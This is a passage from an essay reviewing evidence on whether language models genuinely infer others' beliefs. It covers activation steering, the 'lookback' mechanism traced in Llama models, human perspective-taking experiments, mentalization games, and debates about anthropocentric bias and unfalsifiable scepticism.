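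Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters like Noor believe. They tried several directions, including a random direction, one pointing away from what was actually true, and one pointing towards "true for the character but actually false". In the last column, a scenario counts only if the model answered both versions correctly.

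| Model and shift | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no shift | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, away from the truth | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, towards a false belief | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no shift | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, away from the truth | 65% | 46% | 44% |
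| DeepSeek, towards a false belief | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral improved from 31% to 58% on the last column, which matters most and works like Kosinski's stricter scoring. The researchers applied the same shift whether or not the character saw the change, so the shift couldn't have given the model information about what she saw. Mistral probably had that information already, but usually gave more weight to what was true. DeepSeek's result looks more like a bias, because the model became much better at stories about false beliefs but worse at the others, and got hardly any more pairs right. Much the same happened with o3-mini when it reasoned for longer.

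The directions partly carried over to other tasks. Zhu and colleagues used the direction found with questions about belief to raise Mistral's accuracy at predicting the actions of mistaken characters from 30% to 40%, and the share of pairs it got right from 26% to 33%. They also found that the words in the stories that most affected the activations along this direction included those for what the character wanted and did, the change, and whether the character noticed it. A representation of belief should depend on this information.

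Later work gives reasons for caution. In a survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen reports that probes read beliefs more accurately from larger models, but that even Pythia-70m, a tiny model, represents what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that the representation of other people's beliefs shifts when researchers change the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, while the representation of the truth stays fairly stable. If the model had worked out Noor's belief from what she saw, irrelevant wording should have little effect on how it represents that belief.

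It is also hard to know what a shift has changed. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chulo and Joshi report steering another small model, Gemma-3-4B, which raised its accuracy on BigToM's belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Using probes for 45 mental activities, they found that activity associated with perceiving emotions had risen and activity associated with questioning and analysis had fallen. They conclude that emotional understanding produces the improvement. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since the emotional activity could be a side effect, but it does show that a shift meant to affect one thing can affect many.

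Relying on BigToM is another weakness of the probing results. If Soubki and Rambow's small models did well on it by learning giveaway patterns, a probe could learn them too. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the probing results to video by decoding a character's beliefs from a model's attention heads, but this kind of probe also shows only what information is present in the model.

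### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model retrieves a character's belief, not just whether it contains one. They wrote very simple stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done unless the story says so, so the correct answer is "beer" when the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains and "unknown" when it is what he believes the cup contains.

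They found the following steps in Llama-3-70B, an open model with 80 layers.

1. The model labels things by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle next to the label "first drink". At "coffee", it does the same with the labels for Carla, the cup and "second drink".
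3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the final token.
4. An attention head finds the place in the story with matching labels, which is the word "beer", and brings back the label "first drink".
5. The model uses that label to find the drink itself, and answers "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 "lookbacks". They work like a cloakroom ticket, with one half pinned to the coat and the other kept by its owner. The attendant finds the coat by matching the halves, without having to know in advance who will come back for what. Similarly, a language model processes the story before the question, so this processing can't depend on what the question asks.

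The labels only identify people and things, as seat numbers do. They don't favour any answer, unlike the shortcut of always naming the first container.

The evidence comes from running the model on two stories and copying activations from one run into the other. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, the characters appear in the opposite order with new drinks, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. If those activations already contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

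Both happened, at different layers. When the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", and when they copied from layers after 56, it answered "tea". The first result is more striking because "beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. Carrying an answer across wouldn't have produced it, but the five steps predict it.

### When Bob can see Carla

Prakash and colleagues then added a sentence in which Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes the right answer about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". They found evidence of a third lookback, in which the model assigns this sentence its own label. When the model later processes the question about Bob, it uses that label to retrieve information about Carla, so it can use what she did to answer the question.

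To test this, they took a story in which one character couldn't see the other and copied in activations from a version in which he could. Copying the sentence about seeing changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only with activations from layers 10 to 23. Copying the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they copied both. One would expect this if the model were matching information from the two places at those layers, because replacing only one would leave a mismatch. The researchers think the model then probably retrieves Carla's label, but say they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

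These experiments satisfy two of the three requirements fairly well. The model stores what Bob knows separately from what Carla knows, and its answer depends on what it has stored. The experiments are less convincing on whether the model worked out Bob's knowledge from what he saw. The prompt states that a character forms a belief only by doing something or observing it, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" otherwise, so the model had to apply a rule about seeing and believing but didn't have to come up with one. The stories also contain no false beliefs, so Bob may not know what is in Carla's cup, but he is never wrong about it.

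### Other stories and longer lists

Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also tried BigToM, which does include false beliefs, and found signs of similar lookbacks at similar layers. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the same experiments. The model also stored the labels in different parts of its activations for the two sets of stories. It may use the same method for both kinds of story but implement it separately for each. That would put it between a single general procedure and the disconnected pieces that Kumar and colleagues found in their trained network.

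They then wrote stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. All three models could answer when nobody saw anyone else, and Qwen, the only one they inspected on these stories, used the same mechanism as before. None could answer consistently once the stories included who could see whom. Tracking who sees whom is the part of the task most specific to theory of mind, and adding one character made it unreliable.

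Labels based on order also become less reliable in longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then copied in activations from a question about Ann in another list, where she comes second and loves pie. A model that looks things up by position would answer "jam", because Joe is second in the original list. A model that looks them up by name would answer "ale", and one that has a direct pointer to the answer would answer "pie". The answer therefore indicates which method the model used, just as diagnostic items in a test help distinguish between ways of reaching an answer.

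When a list had 20 entries, each linking three items instead of two, position controlled the model's answers about entries at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. For those middle entries, the model relied more on names and direct pointers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models. The steps that Prakash and colleagues traced therefore probably don't fully explain how a model follows a story with many characters, although looking up Bob by name would work just as well for tracking what he knows.

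### What comes first in training

A model's training history can also be informative. If a model works out David's belief from the events in the story, we would expect it to learn to track events before it learns to infer beliefs. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on versions of two open model families, Olmo2 and Pythia, saved at different points in training. They measured the models' answers, not their activations, so the results are evidence about how the ability develops rather than about its mechanism.

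In one story, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he watches. The model completes a sentence about David, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "garage" and "fridge". They used 192 such passages, and another 768 to test the model on facts, such as where the object ended up or who moved it.

The Pythia models stayed at chance on the belief task at every size. They had trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the Olmo2 models had trained on about 4 to 5 trillion. Only the two larger Olmo2 models improved, and they did so late in training. The largest, Olmo2 13b, generally became accurate about the facts before beliefs, and stayed more accurate about the facts.

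That order fits the idea that the model builds beliefs out of facts, but doesn't prove it. Models tend to learn easier things first, and "Where is the wine?" is an easier question whether or not the harder one depends on it. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) found a similar difference in fully trained models. Most answered questions about the world better than questions about minds in newly generated stories. This difference does suggest that belief questions require more than storing the facts.

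Other results from Olmo2 13b are evidence against an orderly inference from facts to beliefs. The table shows its average accuracy over the saved copies, not its accuracy at the end of training.

| | "David thinks the wine is in the…" | "David goes to get the wine from the…" |
|---|---|---|
| David missed the move | 67.5% | 29.5% |
| David watched the move | 50.3% | 78.1% |

The word "thinks" pushed the model towards the old location whether or not David had watched the move. That makes it a surface cue, which the model could plausibly have learned because people often write "he thinks" when someone is wrong. Later training to make the model useful as an assistant improved its answers about a mistaken David when the sentence didn't include "thinks", but the word's effect persisted.

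The model even tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although Marta herself had moved it to the fridge. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of mistake about Mark and the cat. Olmo2 13b was also more likely to get Marta's belief wrong when David had missed the move, as if it had mixed up the two people. It could identify who moved the wine, but it usually gave the wrong name when asked who had first put it in the garage.

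Rivière and colleagues point out that this last failure is odd, because the characters' beliefs differ as a result of what each did with the wine. If the model can't identify that David put the wine in the garage, it is hard to see how it inferred that he expects to find it there. It might hold the information but fail to use it for that question, as Sobotka and colleagues found with models playing games. But together, the errors look more like a collection of partial habits than one process that works out who knows what.

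### The reasoning a model writes out

The steps that a reasoning model writes out may not show how it reached its answer. A sceptic looking for the inference might find it stated in a sentence such as "Sally did not see the move, so she thinks the marble is in the basket", but a model learns to write such sentences from human explanations and can produce one whether or not that reasoning led to its answer. Zhong and colleagues' trained model had excellent scores on Hi-ToM even though its written reasoning made little sense.

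The games are another reason for doubt, because they show that what a model writes can be a poor guide to the information inside it. Sobotka and colleagues asked models directly about the hidden facts, and in four of five comparisons the answers were less accurate than a probe reading the models' activations. The exception was a word-guessing game for which the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe. The models gave direct answers, though, rather than long chains of reasoning.

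Written reasoning can provide some evidence of an inference, because the model processes its own text before it answers. A researcher could change "Sally did not see the move" to "Sally saw the move" in the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the answer changed to "the box", this would show that the written step affects the answer, just as a causal intervention can show that an activation does; if the answer stayed the same, the step probably doesn't affect it. Without a test like this, written reasoning is weaker evidence than a well-designed intervention.

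### Inference or bookkeeping

Even if a model keeps track of who saw what and uses this to answer, a sceptic could call it bookkeeping. For Bob and the bottle, the model matches labels for a person and an object and returns whatever it stored with them. These steps aren't specific to minds, and the same ones could retrieve what Bob paid for. When Bob can see Carla, the model seems to add her entries to his, much as an office computer gives one employee access to another's files without inferring what the employee believes. What Bob wants plays no part, and the model doesn't have to predict what he will do. On this view, the word "believe" in the question only determines whose entries the model looks up.

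A defender of the model can reply that any process looks like bookkeeping when described in small enough steps. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that single neurons in the human brain encode other people's beliefs, and one could also describe how those neurons signal each other without mentioning understanding. To pass the Sally-Anne test, a child has to keep track of what Sally has seen separately from what the child has seen, update that record when Sally sees something new, and use it to answer. A model that does all this meets the definition of mental-state inference, and calling the process bookkeeping doesn't identify anything it lacks.

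The defender is right that the small steps don't disqualify a model. A representation of belief is an intervening variable in Whiten's sense. It connects more kinds of evidence to more predictions and judgments than a list of who has access to what does. Someone who understands Sally can learn what she knows from a window, a phone call or her own actions, and can use it to predict where she will look and whether she will be surprised, and to decide whether to blame her.

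By that standard, the mechanism for Bob and Carla is a small part of theory of mind. It connects what a person did, or a direct statement about who can see whom, to answers about what a container holds. This rules out a memorised answer or a rule about the first container as the explanation for those answers, but it doesn't show that the model infers beliefs in general. The directions that Zhu and colleagues found connect a little more. One found with belief questions also affected predictions of actions, but the effect was modest and the representations were fragile.

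A better experiment would change a model's internal record of whether Sally saw the move, then check whether its answers about her search, her surprise and her blame all changed together. It would also check whether the same record changes when Sally sees the move through a window or hears about it by phone. None of these studies did this. Outside researchers couldn't try it on GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the model's activations.

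## Whether the demand for inference is fair

People who suspect language models of being imposters demand that a right answer come from the right kind of process, which they seldom demand of other people. This demand faces four main objections: people take shortcuts too, sceptics may never say what would satisfy them, a machine needn't work the way we do, and it may not matter how a machine works if its answers are right.

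### People take shortcuts too

You expect a waiter to bring the bill because that is what waiters do, not because you have worked out what he believes. The objection from parity starts from cases like this:

1. Adults often rely on habit, familiar scripts or their own point of view when they predict or interpret other people.
2. This doesn't make adults imposters.
3. So it doesn't make a language model an imposter either.

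*Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) gives good evidence for the first premise. A participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a rack with 16 slots, and the director told the participant which objects to move. The director couldn't see into some of the slots. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles and the director saw only the two larger ones. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see. But the candle hidden from him was smaller still, so it fitted his words best from the participant's point of view.

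The 20 participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of trials like this one, and moved it in 17%. They never reached for it when the director's words didn't fit it, such as when it was a toy monkey. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 40 people who had hidden the objects themselves, and so knew that the director couldn't see the objects. These people still reached for or grabbed the hidden object in 20% of trials.

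Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, concluded that even adults don't reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what others do. According to *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, they gave the director a false belief about what was hidden, which made listeners no better at using the director's perspective.

The shortcut of taking things from one's own point of view is quick and usually works, which is probably why people use it. Keysar and Barr's team point out that speakers tend to choose words that suit the listener, and can correct her if she still misunderstands.

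The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect scores from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. Some arguments against language models have this fault. Ullman assumed that people would find his altered stories trivial, but people failed half of the similar alterations that Strachan and colleagues gave them.

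### Correcting the first guess

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because people can fall back on inference when a shortcut fails. A listener who used only her own point of view would have moved the hidden candle nearly every time, but participants moved it in 17% of trials. In another 6%, they started to reach for the hidden object and then changed their minds. They also took longer to settle on the right object when the hidden one fitted the director's words. Keysar and Barr's team think the listeners used what they knew about the director's view to correct a first guess. The team couldn't tell whether this knowledge had also influenced the guess itself.

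*Error rate on the director's task* divides the listener's job into working out the other person's perspective, keeping it in mind, and using it to choose a response, and a mistake can come from any of these steps. *Perspective-taking across cultures* notes that adults easily work out what someone else can see, yet often fail to use it when they interpret what that person says. If so, in many of the mistakes with the candles, the listener failed to use an inference they had made or could easily have made.

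Psychologists disagree about how strongly people are biased toward their own viewpoint. *Adolescents are delayed at inferring complex social intentions in others* reports that later evidence weighs heavily against the idea that adults always start from their own viewpoint. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the director task reliably tests theory of mind. A listener could do well by following the rule "ignore the blocked slots", without thinking about the director. So neither mistakes nor successes on the task are perfect evidence of how people use theory of mind.

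Apperly and Butterfill proposed a more general account of human shortcuts in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?* (2009). One system tracks "belief-like states" quickly and with little effort, but is inflexible. The other develops later, takes more effort, and can handle beliefs of any kind. They compare this to how people judge quantity, where they can see at a glance that there are three coins on a table but have to count seventeen.

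The account predicts that the quick system will fail at particular kinds of problem in both children and adults. Low, Apperly and colleagues, in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, call these failures "signature limits". Experimenters have found one in the eye movements of three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults, which didn't reflect an actor's mistake about what an object was. The participants' considered spoken answers were much more flexible. Cognition and Culture's *Another look at the two-systems model of mindreading* lists explaining infants' results in false-belief experiments among the quick system's main purposes, though those results have been hard to repeat.

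If this account is right, a machine that answered most questions by a shortcut and inferred beliefs when the shortcut failed would be much like us, and it would be unfair to call it an imposter. To test whether a model does this, researchers need items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and they have to avoid hinting that anything is wrong. Most of the evidence so far doesn't meet both conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted Mary's behaviour well after a reminder that she didn't know about the mould, but the reminder gave it part of what it was supposed to infer. Written reasoning, which gives a model a chance to correct itself unprompted, helped with many of the altered stories but made o3-mini worse at stories in which the character was right.

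### Whether people and models fail in the same places

The parity objection would be stronger if people and models failed on the same items. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in two games against computer opponents. "Mentalization" here means inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using those inferences to guide one's own choices.

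In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest opponent learned which moves tended to win, without predicting what the player would do. The next one predicted the player's next move from her past moves, and the most sophisticated also took into account that the player might be predicting its moves. Each opponent played 40 rounds. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the players' choices to estimate whether the players had adjusted to an opponent's level.

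| Player | Simplest opponent | Middle opponent | Most sophisticated opponent | Change in score per round with each step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Adjusted | Partly adjusted | Didn't adjust | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek | Adjusted | Partly adjusted | Didn't adjust | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | Adjusted | Adjusted | Adjusted | +0.06 |

A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. People and DeepSeek had trouble with the same opponents, but DeepSeek's score fell about seven times as steeply. GPT-5 did better than people against every opponent, and did best against the hardest one. Weaknesses shared with people therefore can't explain GPT-5's results, and can explain DeepSeek's only in part.

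This comparison is by opponent, not by round, so it doesn't show whether people and DeepSeek made the same mistakes in the same rounds. They could have failed against the hardest opponent for different reasons. The fitted models describe patterns in the choices but, as Sohail and colleagues accept, can't reveal the mechanism inside a closed system such as GPT-5.

The other game shows why that matters. The player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for the effect of its own choices on the employee's. People worked in 34% of rounds and DeepSeek in only 1%, which made DeepSeek very easy to catch. When the researchers had DeepSeek predict the employer's choice before making its own, it worked in 40% of rounds and its average payoff rose from 0.36 to 0.50, compared with 0.55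 for people.

Sohail and colleagues credit the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse than chance, so their higher earnings with this prompt can't have come from predicting the employer accurately. Varying their choices may have been enough to earn more, since an employer that tracks past behaviour can easily exploit someone who always shirks. GPT-4.1 did predict the employer better than chance, so its improvement is better evidence of reasoning about an opponent.

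### Sceptics who never say what would satisfy them

Gilestro (*The Mimicry Trap*, 2026) argues that people who dismiss a performance as "mere mimicry" often can't say what evidence would change their minds. A claim about what a system can do is empirical only if some result would count against it. Yet some sceptics attribute a model's success on any test to imitation, leaked answers or surface patterns. Gilestro concludes that their verdict comes from a prior belief about machines, not from the evidence.

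One of his historical examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose book of poems came out in 1773. Printers had refused to believe she wrote them, so eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied later that she was a poet. Gilestro says he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and is not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything at issue in AI.

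He asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving, both in what they do and in what researchers find inside them, and to say at what point they would concede that the models are no longer mimicking. Their answer must describe a test that someone could run, the same result must also count in favour of a person or an animal, and they must set the standard before the results come in.

Gilestro doesn't reject scepticism in general. He separates kinds that respond to evidence from kinds that don't.

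| Scepticism he accepts | Scepticism he rejects |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the answers to a particular test were in the training data | Dismissing every success because the model learned from human text |
| Asking whether a model's words are connected to the world, and saying what would show it | Defining intelligence as handling meaning, then describing models as handling only form |
| Criticising a benchmark because it rewards fluent writing | Holding that no possible measurement could show intelligence |
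| Asking what training to predict the next word leads a model to learn | Concluding that a model can't reason because it only predicts the next word |

He sets aside claims that real meaning requires a body or a place in social life, because he is discussing intelligence and not meaning. He also leaves open whether high scores on theory-of-mind tests amount to having a theory of mind.

Gilestro's sharpest criticism is of sceptics who say that a model lacks some essence that would make no difference to its behaviour or internal workings. No observation could be evidence for or against that claim. Mental-state inference isn't such an essence, because diagnostic items can distinguish it from the rule about leaving the room.

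The altered-item tests meet Gilestro's first condition, since anyone can run and score them. They meet the second only for alterations that people pass. Ullman's version of the argument has trouble meeting the third, because he thought that knowledge of how a model works could outweigh a pass on all his variations. Gilestro also wants evidence about mechanisms to count, but for a model as well as against it. A sceptic who appeals to the mechanism therefore has to say what finding would count in the model's favour.

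Critics have a good reason to write new alterations whenever a model passes the old ones, because developers can train on published items. They can do this without moving the goalposts, just as a teacher can set new questions each year without making the exam harder, provided the syllabus and pass mark stay the same. A critic could commit in advance to accepting that a model has theory of mind if it does as well as people on many kinds of alteration written after its training ended.

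The best internal tests do rather better. Prakash and colleagues' account of how a model finds Bob's drink predicted a particular wrong answer, and that prediction could have failed. Nobody can run the same experiment on a person's brain, but a similar result in a person would count in their favour, as the second condition requires. A sceptic who still calls the mechanism bookkeeping can also meet Gilestro's standard by naming an effect the mechanism lacks, such as an effect on the model's answers about whether Bob will be surprised.

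Defenders of language models should meet the same standard. Someone who blames every failure by a model on odd wording, excessive caution or too little time to reason also holds a view that no evidence could count against.

### A different process or no inference

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution must lack generality. In their view, generality and flexibility make a process competent, whether or not it resembles ours. A model might add numbers by a general method that no person uses. A table of memorised sums isn't general, because it can't deal with sums that aren't in it.

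This is right, but "not the human inference" and "no inference" are different charges. Consider three systems that predict where Sally will look for her marble:

| How the system works | Does it infer what Sally believes? | Might people do it this way? |
|---|---|---|
| It imagines having seen only what Sally saw, and asks where it would look | Yes | Yes |
| It keeps a list of facts for each character, updates the lists after every event, and combines Sally's list with what she wants | Yes | Probably not |
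| It names the old place if Sally was out of the room | No | Sometimes, as a shortcut |

Rejecting the second system because it keeps lists would be chauvinism. The third fails because its answer stays the same when Sally watches through the window. Diagnostic items can expose the third system. They can't distinguish the first two, but finding imposters doesn't require that distinction.

The second and third systems differ partly in degree, since developers could keep adding exceptions to the rule. Millière and Rathkopf's standard of generality still helps, but it doesn't set a minimum for how general a process must be.

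Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. Someone might object that people are the only sensible standard, because they are the only clear example we have of creatures that reason about minds in language. But if the definition of an ability included the material people are made of, no computer could have that ability, and we wouldn't need an experiment to find that out.

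Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Models can have similar trouble. In one case that Millière and Rathkopf describe, researchers found that people were better than models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received training and feedback and the models had received neither. Once another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better. In Sohail and colleagues' games, the conditions favored the models, which could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember the rounds and choose within a few seconds.

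Something else in the same network can also override a general ability. Millière and Rathkopf cite research on small networks trained to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. After a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until later training removed them. Something similar might happen when a language model gives the stock answer to a story that looks like the Sally-Anne test.

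However, some difficulties don't excuse a model's failure. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Pi and colleagues traced GPT-4's failures with transparent containers mostly to the step of inferring what someone knows from what they can see. That step isn't independent of theory of mind, so those failures count against the model.

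### If the answers are right

The last objection is that none of this matters to anyone who uses the system:

1. People deal with a system through what it says and does.
2. If that is right in every case, a different process would make no difference to them.
3. So they needn't care whether the system infers anything.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes a similar view of the Turing test. He says how a system passes is "irrelevant" to the judge, who responds only to its output. We don't check how a person's neurons fire before we call her intelligent, either. For Rapaport, internal processing matters only if the output falls short. He still considers the answers of today's models untrustworthy.

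The second premise is true, but nobody can ever use it, because tests never cover every case. With any system that someone could actually build, unlike Block's machine, people have to predict how it will do in untried cases from how it did in the ones they tried, and knowing how it produces its answers can help.

Suppose an office uses an AI assistant that has to notice when a colleague has missed a message. The developers test two versions on 1,000 cases, in 10 of which the colleague has missed a message. The first version treats every message in the group chat as read by everyone, so it is right 99% of the time but misses all ten of those cases. The second works out what each person has seen but makes a random error in 1% of cases, so it also scores about 99%. On average, it catches 9.9 of the ten and sends about ten unnecessary reminders.

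The developers can tell the two assistants apart without looking inside them, just by reporting the score on missed messages separately. They might then improve the first version by adding the rule "if her calendar says she is on leave, she hasn't read it". If all ten people in the test were on leave, the first version would now get everything right.

A week later, a manager moves a meeting from two o'clock to three and announces it in the chat. Asha is at her desk, and her calendar shows nothing unusual. An hour after the announcement, she writes to a colleague, "See you at two". An assistant that works out what Asha believes would take this as a sign that she missed the change and tell her the new time. The version with two rules would assume that she knows. The test included no case like this one, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the scores, but anyone who knew how the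 two versions worked could have.

Rapaport concedes that the process matters once the output fails, but Asha's colleagues would have wanted to know about the process before she turned up an hour early.

A system that infers beliefs can still infer them incorrectly. For example, Asha may have read the announcement and typed "two" by mistake. In some offices a rule would be better. If the software makes everyone press a button to confirm that they have read an announcement, an assistant that reminds those who haven't pressed it may be cheaper and more reliable than one that tries to work out what they know. The rule is safe there because the office has set up the button so that it nearly always shows correctly who has read the announcement.
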